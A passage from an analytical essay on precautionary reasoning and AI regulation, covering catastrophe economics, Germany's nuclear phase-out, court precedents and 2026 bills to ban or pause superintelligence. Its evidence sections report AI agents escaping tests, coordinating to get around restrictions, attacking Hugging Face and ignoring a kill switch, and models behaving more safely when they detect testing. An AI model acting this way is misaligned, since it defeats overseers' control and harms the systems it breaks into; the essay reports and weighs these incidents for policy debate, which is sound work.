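The argument is weak if any of its premises is false. If a government could safely wait, for example, it could collect better evidence first and avoid an expensive mistake. The conclusion is also vague, since "act" could mean anything from requiring a test to banning the technology.

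### Vast losses and small probabilities

Critics of the first premise point out that many ordinary losses are also irreversible, including the deaths of people who needed a medicine that a ban delayed. The usual reply draws on a 1974 result by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed that when people cannot undo a choice and expect to learn more later, keeping the other choice open has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. A society that delays a technology can usually adopt it later, but nobody can reverse human extinction. Delay can still cause deaths, however, and the reply supports postponing a technology much more strongly than abandoning it permanently.

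The second premise raises a harder problem, which economists have studied mostly in connection with climate change. A risk has a "fat tail" if larger losses become less likely only slowly. Suppose that a loss ten times as large is always ten times less likely:

$1 billion × 1/100 = $10 million

$10 billion × 1/1,000 = $10 million

$100 billion × 1/10,000 = $10 million.

Each further line adds $10 million to the expected loss, so the total depends on how long the list is. If a loss ten times as large were only a hundredth as likely, the lines would add $10 million, $1 million, $100,000 and so on, and the total would stay close to $11 million however long the list was.

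Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that uncertainty itself is a reason to give more weight to extreme outcomes. An analyst with limited data does not know how widely the possible outcomes spread, and must allow for the chance that they spread very widely. He also used a standard assumption that losing a dollar hurts people more the poorer they are, so the harm from losing another dollar grows without limit as they approach total ruin. Together, these give what he called the "dismal theorem", in which the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite. In the version published in 2009, he concluded that the risk of catastrophe could easily matter more to climate policy than discounting.

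In a 2010 paper that he called a draft for discussion, William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only "under limited conditions". One condition is that total ruin must be infinitely bad. A society that believed this would give up almost everything to avoid a minute chance of ruin, and no society does. If ruin is enormously but not infinitely bad, the expected loss is finite and officials can compare it with the cost of a precaution. But the result may depend mostly on how bad they assume ruin to be.

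Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particular mathematics, and the ideas are more persuasive. His theorem does not justify unlimited spending on every possible catastrophe, but an analyst who looks only at likely outcomes may miss most of the expected loss.

Extreme losses can also make expected value give absurd advice. Philosophers call one example Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $100 from a passer-by and threatens otherwise to kill a trillion trillion people by magic. Even if the passer-by puts the chance of this at one in a billion billion, the expected number of deaths is

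1/10¹⁸ × 10²⁴ = 1 million.

In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to harm a vast number of people unless a passer-by gives him money. The threat is very unlikely to be real, but expected value favours paying because so many people would be harmed if it were. If the passer-by becomes more sceptical, the stranger can threaten more people. A government that reasoned this way could justify banning almost anything.

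One defence against arguments from tiny probabilities of disaster is to ignore a disaster unless someone can explain how it would happen, as the German judges did in the collider case. Another is to point out that the opposite choice also carries a tiny probability of disaster. A ban on AI, for instance, might end in extinction if AI could have helped to stop a terrible pandemic. When both sides rely on minute probabilities that nobody can estimate, neither has made a strong case.

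Supporters of AI regulation mostly deny that their case involves such tiny probabilities. In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, the median answer from AI researchers to one question was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject such estimates as meaningless because there are no past data to check them against.

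Narayanan and Kapoor are right that 5% is an opinion, not a measurement. But the same lack of data undermines claims that the chance is close to zero. The second premise is therefore easiest to defend in its weaker form, that nobody can put a reliable upper limit on the probability. This is enough to justify taking the danger seriously, but it doesn't give a regulator a number for a cost-benefit calculation.

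### Whether a warning comes first

Waiting for stronger evidence would be much safer if small accidents reliably came before large ones. A regulator could then let AI companies carry on, watch for the first serious accidents and tighten the rules afterwards. Small accidents often do come first in the nuclear industry, where near misses are far more common than meltdowns.

Casper and colleagues answer that a system can work well for a long time and then fail disastrously. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. They think this record encouraged people to neglect safety warnings. The example supports their point imperfectly, because there was plenty of warning. Engineers had found heat damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after several earlier shuttle flights, and some of them argued against the launch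 the night before, but managers went ahead.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that Robert Morris, a Cornell student, released on the early internet in 1988, apparently to count the machines connected to it. The program copied itself out of control and affected 5–10% of those machines within a day. Researchers had known about such weaknesses for years. The government prosecuted Morris, but nobody redesigned the network's security while the network was still small enough to change fairly easily. By 2002, commercial providers and millions of users depended on the old design.

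These cases weaken the claim that disasters come without warning, but they also suggest that a warning may not be enough. One remedy is for a government to decide in advance how to respond to a particular warning. For example, it could require outside tests now and a halt to release if a model passes a set level of skill at designing viruses. People who disagree about whether or when a model will reach that level can still agree on the response. Transformer, an AI news site, notes that this closely resembles the "if-then commitments" some AI companies have already made.

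A regulator that waited for an AI model to fail a test before acting might wait too long. The California report, written in 2025, notes evidence that models can often tell when someone is testing them, which could make them look safer in tests than they would be in use. The report describes the effects so far as benign. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was at least a visible warning, but it came from an actual loss of control, not from a test that worked as intended.

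Developers might also have too little time to respond. Hatz describes Toby Ord's argument that secrets would leak from a leading AI project, as they did to Soviet spies from the American atomic bomb project, so rivals would stay close behind. A developer that left safety research until just before it built a very powerful system would then have little time to do it. This is a good reason to start the research early, which costs relatively little, but a weaker reason to stop building AI, since rivals might continue.

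### The risks of precaution

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, disputes the fourth premise. He argues that precaution creates risks of its own, so a rule against taking risks would forbid the precaution as well as the activity. Ethics Unwrapped reports that he calls the precautionary principle "hopelessly vague" and "incoherent" for such reasons. For example, a regulator that stopped AI research to prevent a disaster might also prevent the development of a vaccine. Sunstein suspects that people overlook this because they mind losses more than they value gains of the same size, so they notice the harm a new technology may do and forget the benefits they would miss without it.

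This criticism applies most strongly to the rule that every proponent must prove safety, and much less to the Rio rule, which already limits governments to cost-effective measures. People are also biased in the other direction. Ethics Unwrapped points out that they often give more weight to what they can see now, such as the profit from an AI product, than to a distant and hypothetical disaster.

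In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein proposed a narrow rule for cases in which the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities. Under this rule, a regulator should identify the worst outcome of each option and consider choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Before choosing, it should consider how much worse the other options' worst outcomes are and what it would give up to avoid them.

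The rule works well for a modest precaution such as outside testing of AI models. The worst likely result of requiring the tests is a delay of some months and a few wasted millions, whereas without the requirement the government might miss a chance to stop a catastrophe. A ban is harder to judge because it could also lead to disaster. A less careful country might build the technology first, or people might die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. Sunstein himself regards cases that combine large benefits, unknown probabilities and a catastrophic outcome as among the most difficult.

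### What Germany's nuclear phase-out cost

Germany's response to the 2011 Fukushima accident is an unusually well-measured example of the risks of precaution. The country closed eight of its 17 reactors almost at once and decided to close the others by 2022. German reactors had never had a major accident, and the tsunami that flooded Fukushima did not make one more likely.

*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate how other plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The extra coal produced more air pollution, which increases deaths from heart and lung disease.

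The often-quoted figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year from Germany's nuclear phase-out comes from an earlier working paper, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). According to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, the economists found that local air pollution rose by about 12%. They put the total cost of the phase-out at $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for the effects of that pollution. If nearly all of the $8.7 billion was for deaths, they valued each death at almost $8 million. The published version gives a lower total of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

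A simple calculation shows how dangerous the reactors would have had to be to justify these costs. Take the lowest estimate, €3 billion a year, and assume a disaster costing €1 trillion, roughly ten times the Tokyo court's figure for Fukushima. The phase-out breaks even if it prevents one such disaster every

€1 trillion / €3 billion ≈ 330 years.

Spread over about nine reactors, that is one disaster in 3,000 reactor-years. The world has had three major accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 6,700, and even Fukushima cost far less than €1 trillion. At €8 billion a year, the disaster rate would have had to be nearly three times as high as one in 3,000. Jarvis and his co-authors therefore seem right that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

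The study has limits, though. The figure of 1,100 deaths is a statistical estimate, made by applying earlier research on air pollution to the estimated increase, so the individual victims can't be identified. The result also depends on what would have happened without the phase-out. If Germany built more wind and solar power because it was closing reactors, some of the extra coal use would have been temporary. A country with cleaner spare plants would have had fewer deaths. Someone who agreed with Weitzman that the worst nuclear accident might cost far more than €1 trillion would also do the calculation differently.

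The nuclear phase-out shows that a large precaution can kill people, but it doesn't show how many a ban on AI would kill. Economists could see which coal plants ran when the reactors closed, but nobody can observe the medicines that researchers would have discovered with an AI system that was never built because of a ban. Estimates of both the harm and the benefit of a ban on AI are therefore largely guesswork.

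### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

Five days before Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of risk. They feared that major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. In the meantime, they wanted more research, more openness from developers and a system to give early warning of dangerous abilities. They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

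Casper and colleagues replied that requiring strong evidence before regulators act can stop them from collecting that evidence. Developers hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Fear of lawsuits may also stop companies from recording dangers. Some harms are much easier to study than others, so a government that acts only on published findings will tend to neglect the difficult ones.

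"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" compares calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which exaggerated scientific doubts to delay regulation. It also complains that the statement "A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy" didn't disclose five of its 17 authors' ties to businesses that AI laws might affect. The complaint about disclosure is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the statement's argument is wrong. The historical comparison also has a gap, because by the 1950s researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the companies' own studies confirmed it. Nobody outside the AI companies has comparable evidence of a coming catastrophe, and there is no public sign that the companies do.

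Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, for example by banning a type of model. Process regulation governs how they work, for example by making them register models, assess risks, report incidents or let outsiders check their tests. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules produce information and usually cost less.

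The two groups disagree less on this point than they seem to. The 2024 statement also recommended research into transparency requirements and suggested that a registry of capable models might help. The main question they leave open is how much evidence would justify a costly restriction. Neither group gives a threshold, so an opponent of regulation can always ask for another study.

Newsom asked for expert advice after his veto, which led to "The California Report on Frontier AI Policy". The report argued that policymakers should use models, simulations and comparisons with other industries as well as records of past harm. It noted that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. It also cited oil companies whose scientists forecast global warming fairly accurately decades ago, while the companies publicly stressed the uncertainty.

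The general claim is clearly right, and nuclear licensing has depended on it since the 1950s. But the bomb is a favourable example, because physicists could calculate its effects from a well-tested theory. They can predict the warming from carbon dioxide in much the same way. No such theory links a given AI model to a catastrophe. According to the report, some experts thought the more speculative dangers were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months.

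The report accordingly recommended modest measures, such as publishing safety information, protecting whistleblowers, letting outsiders test models and reporting incidents. SB 53 later adopted several of them. The report took no position on any particular bill. It also mentioned that Anthropic had acted without proof in May 2025, when it added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

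### Safeguard, pause or ban

How much precaution the four premises justify depends on what it costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, or about nine years of the world's output. Suppose also that advanced AI is worth $1 trillion a year, so that losing it permanently would cost $50 trillion in today's terms at a discount rate of 2%.

| Measure | Cost | Cut in the chance of catastrophe needed to break even |
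|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of new models | $10 billion | 0.001 percentage points |
| Pause of one year | $1 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |
| Permanent ban | $50 trillion | 5 percentage points |

The tests are justified if the possible loss is large enough, its probability is not negligible and the cost of precaution is limited. They would break even if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 and they reduced it by a tenth. They would also help a government that preferred to wait and learn, so the case for them does not depend on the claim that waiting is dangerous.

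If AI developers pause for a year and then carry on exactly as before, they mostly delay the danger by a year. A pause reduces the risk only if people use the time, for example to develop better safeguards or to let regulators respond to a warning. Its supporters therefore need some reason to think that this work would take about as long as the pause and that rivals would not use the time to catch up.

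The danger of waiting for proof cannot justify a permanent ban, since a government could stop development now and lift the ban if better evidence arrived. To justify a permanent ban, supporters would have to show that no future research could make advanced AI safe enough, which requires far more than weak evidence. The premise of limited cost is also least plausible for a ban. In the example, a ban would have to remove the entire 5% risk in the 2023 survey, so every country would have to comply.

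Supporters could make the ban pass more easily by counting the lives of all future generations in the loss, but with a large enough number it would pass at almost any probability, as the mugger's threat did. They would do better to propose a conditional pause, which would end when developers can meet a stated test of safety. The four premises support such a pause much better than they support giving up the technology for good.

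## Banning a technology because of a forecast

An owner required to fit a second emergency pump can buy one and keep running the reactor. If a law bans that type of reactor, the owner can't comply by making it safer, however much it spends. It therefore matters more exactly what the law bans, whether a milder measure would have been enough and whether the owner gets compensation.

It also matters who imposes the ban. A legislature can usually act on a political judgement about risk, but an agency must justify its decision with the evidence it has collected, and a court must wait for somebody to bring a case. Legislatures have stopped nuclear plants and an American agency has tried to ban asbestos, with different results.

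### Germany closes its reactors

In 2002 Germany limited how much more electricity each of its reactors could produce before closing. In late 2010 a new government let the reactors run an average of 12 years longer. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament cancelled the extension and set fixed closing dates, the last in 2022. The energy companies E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that these changes violated their property rights.

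The companies had a good factual argument, because Germany's Reactor Safety Commission had reviewed the plants that spring and found them better protected against floods and power failures than Fukushima had been.

The court upheld most of the law in December 2016. It said parliament could treat Fukushima as a reason to leave nuclear power sooner, even without new findings about the danger of German plants. In its 1978 ruling on the Kalkar reactor, the court had said that citizens must bear a small residual risk, but parliament was free to decide that they should no longer bear it. The closures limited the owners' use of their property but were not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired the plants. They still had to be proportionate, which in some respects required compensation.

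RWE and Vattenfall could not use all their 2002 electricity allowances before the new closing dates, and the law did not compensate them for the remainder. It also did not compensate companies that had relied on parliament's recent promise of more time and invested in their plants between October 2010 and March 2011. The court ordered parliament to correct both faults but did not require compensation for the extra years granted in 2010. After further litigation, the government agreed in 2021 to pay about €2.4 billion, more than half of it to Vattenfall.

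The ruling gives a legislature broad freedom to end a dangerous activity, although the legislature may have to pay companies it recently encouraged to invest. But everyone in the case agreed that a reactor accident could spread radiation over a large area, as those at Chernobyl and Fukushima had. Parliament had changed its mind about how much of a known danger to accept. A parliament that banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would also have to decide whether the danger was real.

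### California's moratorium

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until its energy commission could find that a proven, federally approved technology existed for permanently disposing of the waste. The Pacific Gas and Electric Company argued that federal law preempted the rule.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the moratorium in 1983. Justice Byron White wrote that the federal government alone regulates the radiation safety of reactors, so a state could not ban them because it feared an accident. But states had always decided whether a power plant was needed and what it should cost. California's legislators had said that the lack of a place to put used fuel might make the plants unpredictably expensive, and White saw no point in searching for other motives. Two justices would also have let a state refuse nuclear plants for safety reasons.

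The commission has not made the required finding in the decades since, so the apparent pause has worked as a ban. An electricity company can't end the ban by designing a better reactor, because the finding depends on what the federal government does about waste.

American states could soon face a similar limit on AI laws. A federal bill described below would stop them from imposing new requirements that developers disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. States might then have more success restricting data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, on the grounds of their effect on electricity bills. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that voters passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres in November 2026, mainly because of bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

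### The asbestos ban

In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned nearly all products containing asbestos, in stages. Asbestos was known to cause cancer, and the EPA estimated that the ban would save between 148 and 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. But the Toxic Substances Control Act required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately.

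In 1991, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The agency had compared a ban with doing nothing, but had not worked out how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace rules would save. It had also paid too little attention to the dangers of substitutes, such as brakes that might not work as well. For asbestos pipe, it had accepted a cost of at least $128 million to save three lives.

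The judges left the ban in place for products that nobody in the United States was still making. That part of the ban cost companies very little, which suggests that a technology is easiest to ban before anyone depends on it. If so, superintelligence would be easier to ban than current AI models, which companies already sell to millions of customers.

In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA must now ignore cost when it decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, but it still considers cost when it chooses what to do about the risk. In 2024, 35 years after its first attempt, the agency banned the last type of asbestos still used in the United States, and companies challenged that rule too.

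A ban passed by Congress would not face the same test, because courts do not require legislators to compile a record of the alternatives. The legal risk shown by the asbestos case applies mainly to bills that would let an agency decide which AI models to stop.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

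The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that some models already on sale met that definition. The definition in the bill they introduced covered only systems that exceed human performance across most domains, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

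The newer version is narrower but still leaves much undecided. A system might exceed the average adult in most fields without exceeding the best expert in any. Someone would also have to decide which fields count, and whether an exam result shows that a system can do the related job. A system also counts as superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity, a capability nobody could test directly.

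The pause has a much clearer boundary. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that it would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust every year. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Read literally, this rule would also stop a developer from retraining a released model that had started helping people design viruses.

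The pause would end only when the department was fully staffed and had set its rules. As in California, developers could not meet the conditions themselves. If the Senate refused to confirm the department's leaders or Congress did not fund the department properly, a pause meant to last a year or two could continue indefinitely.

People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that a company could lose the assets involved and its authorization to operate. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forcing a company to dissolve.

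Both versions of the bill were still in committee after the November elections. They will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, though the sponsors can reintroduce them. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers, but President Trump could still veto a ban. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard.

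Sanders had already tried a different approach in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including many with a power supply above 20 megawatts. Inspectors can measure a data centre's power supply far more easily than an AI system's intelligence. But the halt would also affect harmless uses of AI, and it would end only after Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity bills and the environment.

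Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in Britain and the United States would ban superintelligent AI. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a British ban would depend even more on legislators' judgement than an American one.

### Bills that would stop a particular model

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Congress Docket summarises the bill as requiring developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that deployed a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

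The senators' bill defines superintelligence but does not ban it. A developer would have to submit its model for testing, but the model would not have to pass. The Energy Secretary would use the results to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This is close to the process regulation that Casper and colleagues want governments to adopt while evidence is weak.

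A June discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), lists no emergency orders among its contents. But in July, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, internal use or deployment of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

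The Secretary could start with a provisional order after only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. Once the order was issued, the developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for it. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff must meet the same standard when an owner challenges an order that took effect immediately.

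A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at the time. A federal court in Washington could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

A rival House bill would give similar powers to the Department of Homeland Security and require companies to build a way to shut down their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

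Anthropic began circulating a narrower draft in October. Outside evaluators who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would take the evidence to a federal judge, according to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware. Only the judge could halt the model. The threat would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

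| | Sanders–Casar | Hawley–Blumenthal | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Superintelligence; during the pause, training with 10²⁵ operations or more | Deploying a model without joining the testing programme | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent threat above the casualty or damage threshold |
| Decision-maker | Congress, then a new department | Congress; the Energy Department runs the tests | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge |
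| Evidence needed about a model | None for the pause | None | Written finding for a final order | Evidence of the imminent threat |
| Burden | Developer, once approvals begin | Developer must take part, but need not prove safety | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Department |
| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of the company | At least $1 million a day | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | Contempt of court for defying the judge |

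The last two proposals use the word "imminent" differently. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or damage. The Secretary could therefore argue that a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster next year poses an imminent risk, because the risk is already present. A developer would reply that "imminent" must mean that the disaster is close. Since 2024, judges have decided such questions of meaning for themselves.

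Anthropic's draft leaves less room for that argument, because the threat itself has to be imminent. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* notes that this standard is hard to meet and was drafted by a company the law would regulate. The draft would also stop every other official from suspending a model. In June 2026, US export controls had interrupted access to two of Anthropic's own models for more than two weeks. An independent judge would protect developers from political interference, but might receive the evidence too late to stop a model that was already spreading.

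### The evidence for a ban

The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act rely heavily on incidents from 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet in July, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to get around their restrictions. According to MeriTalk, the system accessed four other public services besides attacking Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations, and Meta disclosed one similar case.

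These incidents show that current AI agents can attack real computer systems without anyone asking them to, and that developers' barriers can fail. Human mistakes also contributed. Meta's model reached the internet because someone had set up the test wrongly. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, and the research group METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

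Some of the agents' messages sound alarming, such as "Sacrifice rational", but they are poor evidence of the agents' goals because a model trained on human writing can produce dramatic sentences for many reasons. The agents' actions are better evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond to a "kill switch" and got past several other safeguards before someone stopped it manually. That was a serious failure of control, although people could still stop the agent.

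To get from these events to a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, a legislator must assume that far more capable systems will still break their limits, that people will then be unable to stop them and that the damage will be enormous. If each of these has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 12.5%.

If each assumption has a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.1%. The incidents make the first assumption more plausible. They provide much less evidence about the second, since people stopped the agents each time, and almost none about the third.

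The sponsors also mention that people have used AI to create new viruses. This is evidence of a different danger, in which the AI does what someone asks. A model could help a terrorist without being superintelligent, so the permanent ban might not cover it, but the approval system could.

Developers have provided some of the evidence themselves. Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published conditions under which they would stop or pause development. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share offering, according to Tom's Hardware. Common Dreams quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security."

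Such statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger absurd. But a company lists risks in a prospectus partly to protect itself from investor lawsuits, and it doesn't have to think a risk is likely to list it. A promise to stop at a certain point also implies that development is acceptable until then. Altman's remark supports a delay much better than a permanent ban.

Expert forecasts deal with superintelligence more directly. The findings in Sanders's data centre bill quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, as giving a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe out humanity. Of the bill's ten examples of warnings, most concern jobs, and only Hinton's includes a probability of extinction. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome.

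These people know the technology well, and some have a financial interest in its success, so their warnings deserve attention. But Scholz's estimate must be above Hinton's range, which is itself two to four times the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. These forecasts and the survey show that informed people cannot rule out a disaster, but they do not establish how likely one is.

### How the evidence would fare in court

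Congress would need very little evidence to ban superintelligence as ordinary economic regulation. The Supreme Court said in 1993 that a legislature's choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data", and an attack by escaped AI agents is already more than unsupported speculation.

A developer would have a better chance with a free speech claim. Some American appeal courts have treated computer code as speech, and a model's weights might qualify if someone wanted to publish them. In a 1994 case on cable television, the Supreme Court said that a law restricting speech for reasons unrelated to its content must address harms that are "real, not merely conjectural", and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. The government could use the 2026 incidents to meet the first requirement. The second would be harder to meet, because the pause would stop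 research on every covered model, including those with no sign of danger. But judges might well treat training and running a model as conduct rather than speech, which would make the claim much weaker.

Developers would also object that the bill takes their property, since it would have officials supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. American law gives them limited protection. In 1887 the Supreme Court let Kansas ban brewing without compensating a brewer whose buildings had lost most of their value. The court has since required compensation more readily, but mainly where a rule makes land worthless or the government physically takes something. A developer that had already built a banned system could sue, and the government would answer that nobody has a right to keep something that endangers the public.

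A federal official who stopped a particular model would need much more evidence than Congress would. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, but may issue an order to stop a model even if such action is available. In the asbestos case, the EPA lost largely because it had not examined milder measures. The bill does not contain the words "least burdensome", but a Secretary who shut down a model without explaining why better computer security was not enough could still lose in court.

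In the European Union, a restriction needs a scientific assessment showing that the risk is more than hypothetical. Authorities could probably show this for AI agents breaking out of their test environments, because agents have done so several times. For superintelligence, they would have forecasts and an argument extrapolating from present systems. That might be enough if an expert panel set out how the disaster could happen and the evidence for each step, but a collection of quotations from worried people would not be. EU judges usually give legislators wide discretion and reject a measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate. In guidance published in 2000, the European Commission said that precautionary measures should be open to review as the science develops, which suits a pause better than a permanent ban.

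Germany's 2016 ruling would help a parliament that wanted a ban, since the German parliament did not have to wait for new evidence about German reactors. The ban would still have to be proportionate. A developer could argue that requiring approval and testing would protect the public at a much lower cost, and it might claim compensation if a law had recently encouraged it to invest. A private citizen who wanted to force the government to ban superintelligence would face the stricter rules of the collider case. She could do better than the woman in that case, because published research and real incidents support at least the first steps in her account of how a catastrophe could happen. But German courts normally let the state choose among protective measures, so even a strong case might lead only to better regulation.

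### Objections to a ban

Vagueness is a serious problem in any law that can send people to prison, and American judges can refuse to enforce a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. The sponsors can reply that prosecutors would have to prove recklessness, which should protect an engineer who reasonably believed that a system was not superintelligent, but that protection comes only after a trial. It would be better to let the new department publish a list of tests and treat any system that passed a certain number of them as superintelligent. That would make the law clear, but it might ban a system that was good at tests and little else.

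A limit on computing power is clearer still, but it can become out of date. Suppose that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would in four years take

10²⁶ / 2⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²⁴,

which is below the thresholds in all these bills. The Sanders–Casar bill would let the new department adjust its threshold. The FRONTIER Act would allow officials only to raise the one that defines a frontier model, although better methods are a reason to lower it.

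Opponents also say that a ban would move development abroad. The bill's sponsors want international agreements and export controls, and Sanders's data centre bill would stop exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. That bill's findings note that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they would support slowing down if others did too. Their statements are some evidence that a treaty is possible, but also show that they do not want to stop alone.

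An American ban might still reduce the danger if foreign developers depend on American chips or copy American models, but it might increase it by giving the lead to a less careful developer. Which effect would be larger depends on how quickly other countries could catch up, and neither supporters nor opponents of a ban can prove their answer.

The benefits lost would differ greatly between the bill's ban and its pause. Banning a system that nobody has built takes away no current product, but it could prevent medical discoveries that only such a system could make. The pause would immediately stop improvements to models that people already use. Supporters can reply that existing versions would remain available and that a pause of a year or two would only delay most of the gains, but that reply is weaker if the pause has no fixed end.

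Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion article, accepts that the dangers should be taken seriously but objects to giving one federal department so much power over AI, because the department might use it for political ends. The time limits and court review in the FRONTIER Act partly address this objection. The Sanders–Casar bill would set up an advisory board of scientists, but it could not stop a minister from favouring a friendly company.

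### A safety case before training

A licensing law could require developers to make a safety case before training a system, much as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* proposed. If no developer could make the case successfully, the law would amount to a ban even without using the word.

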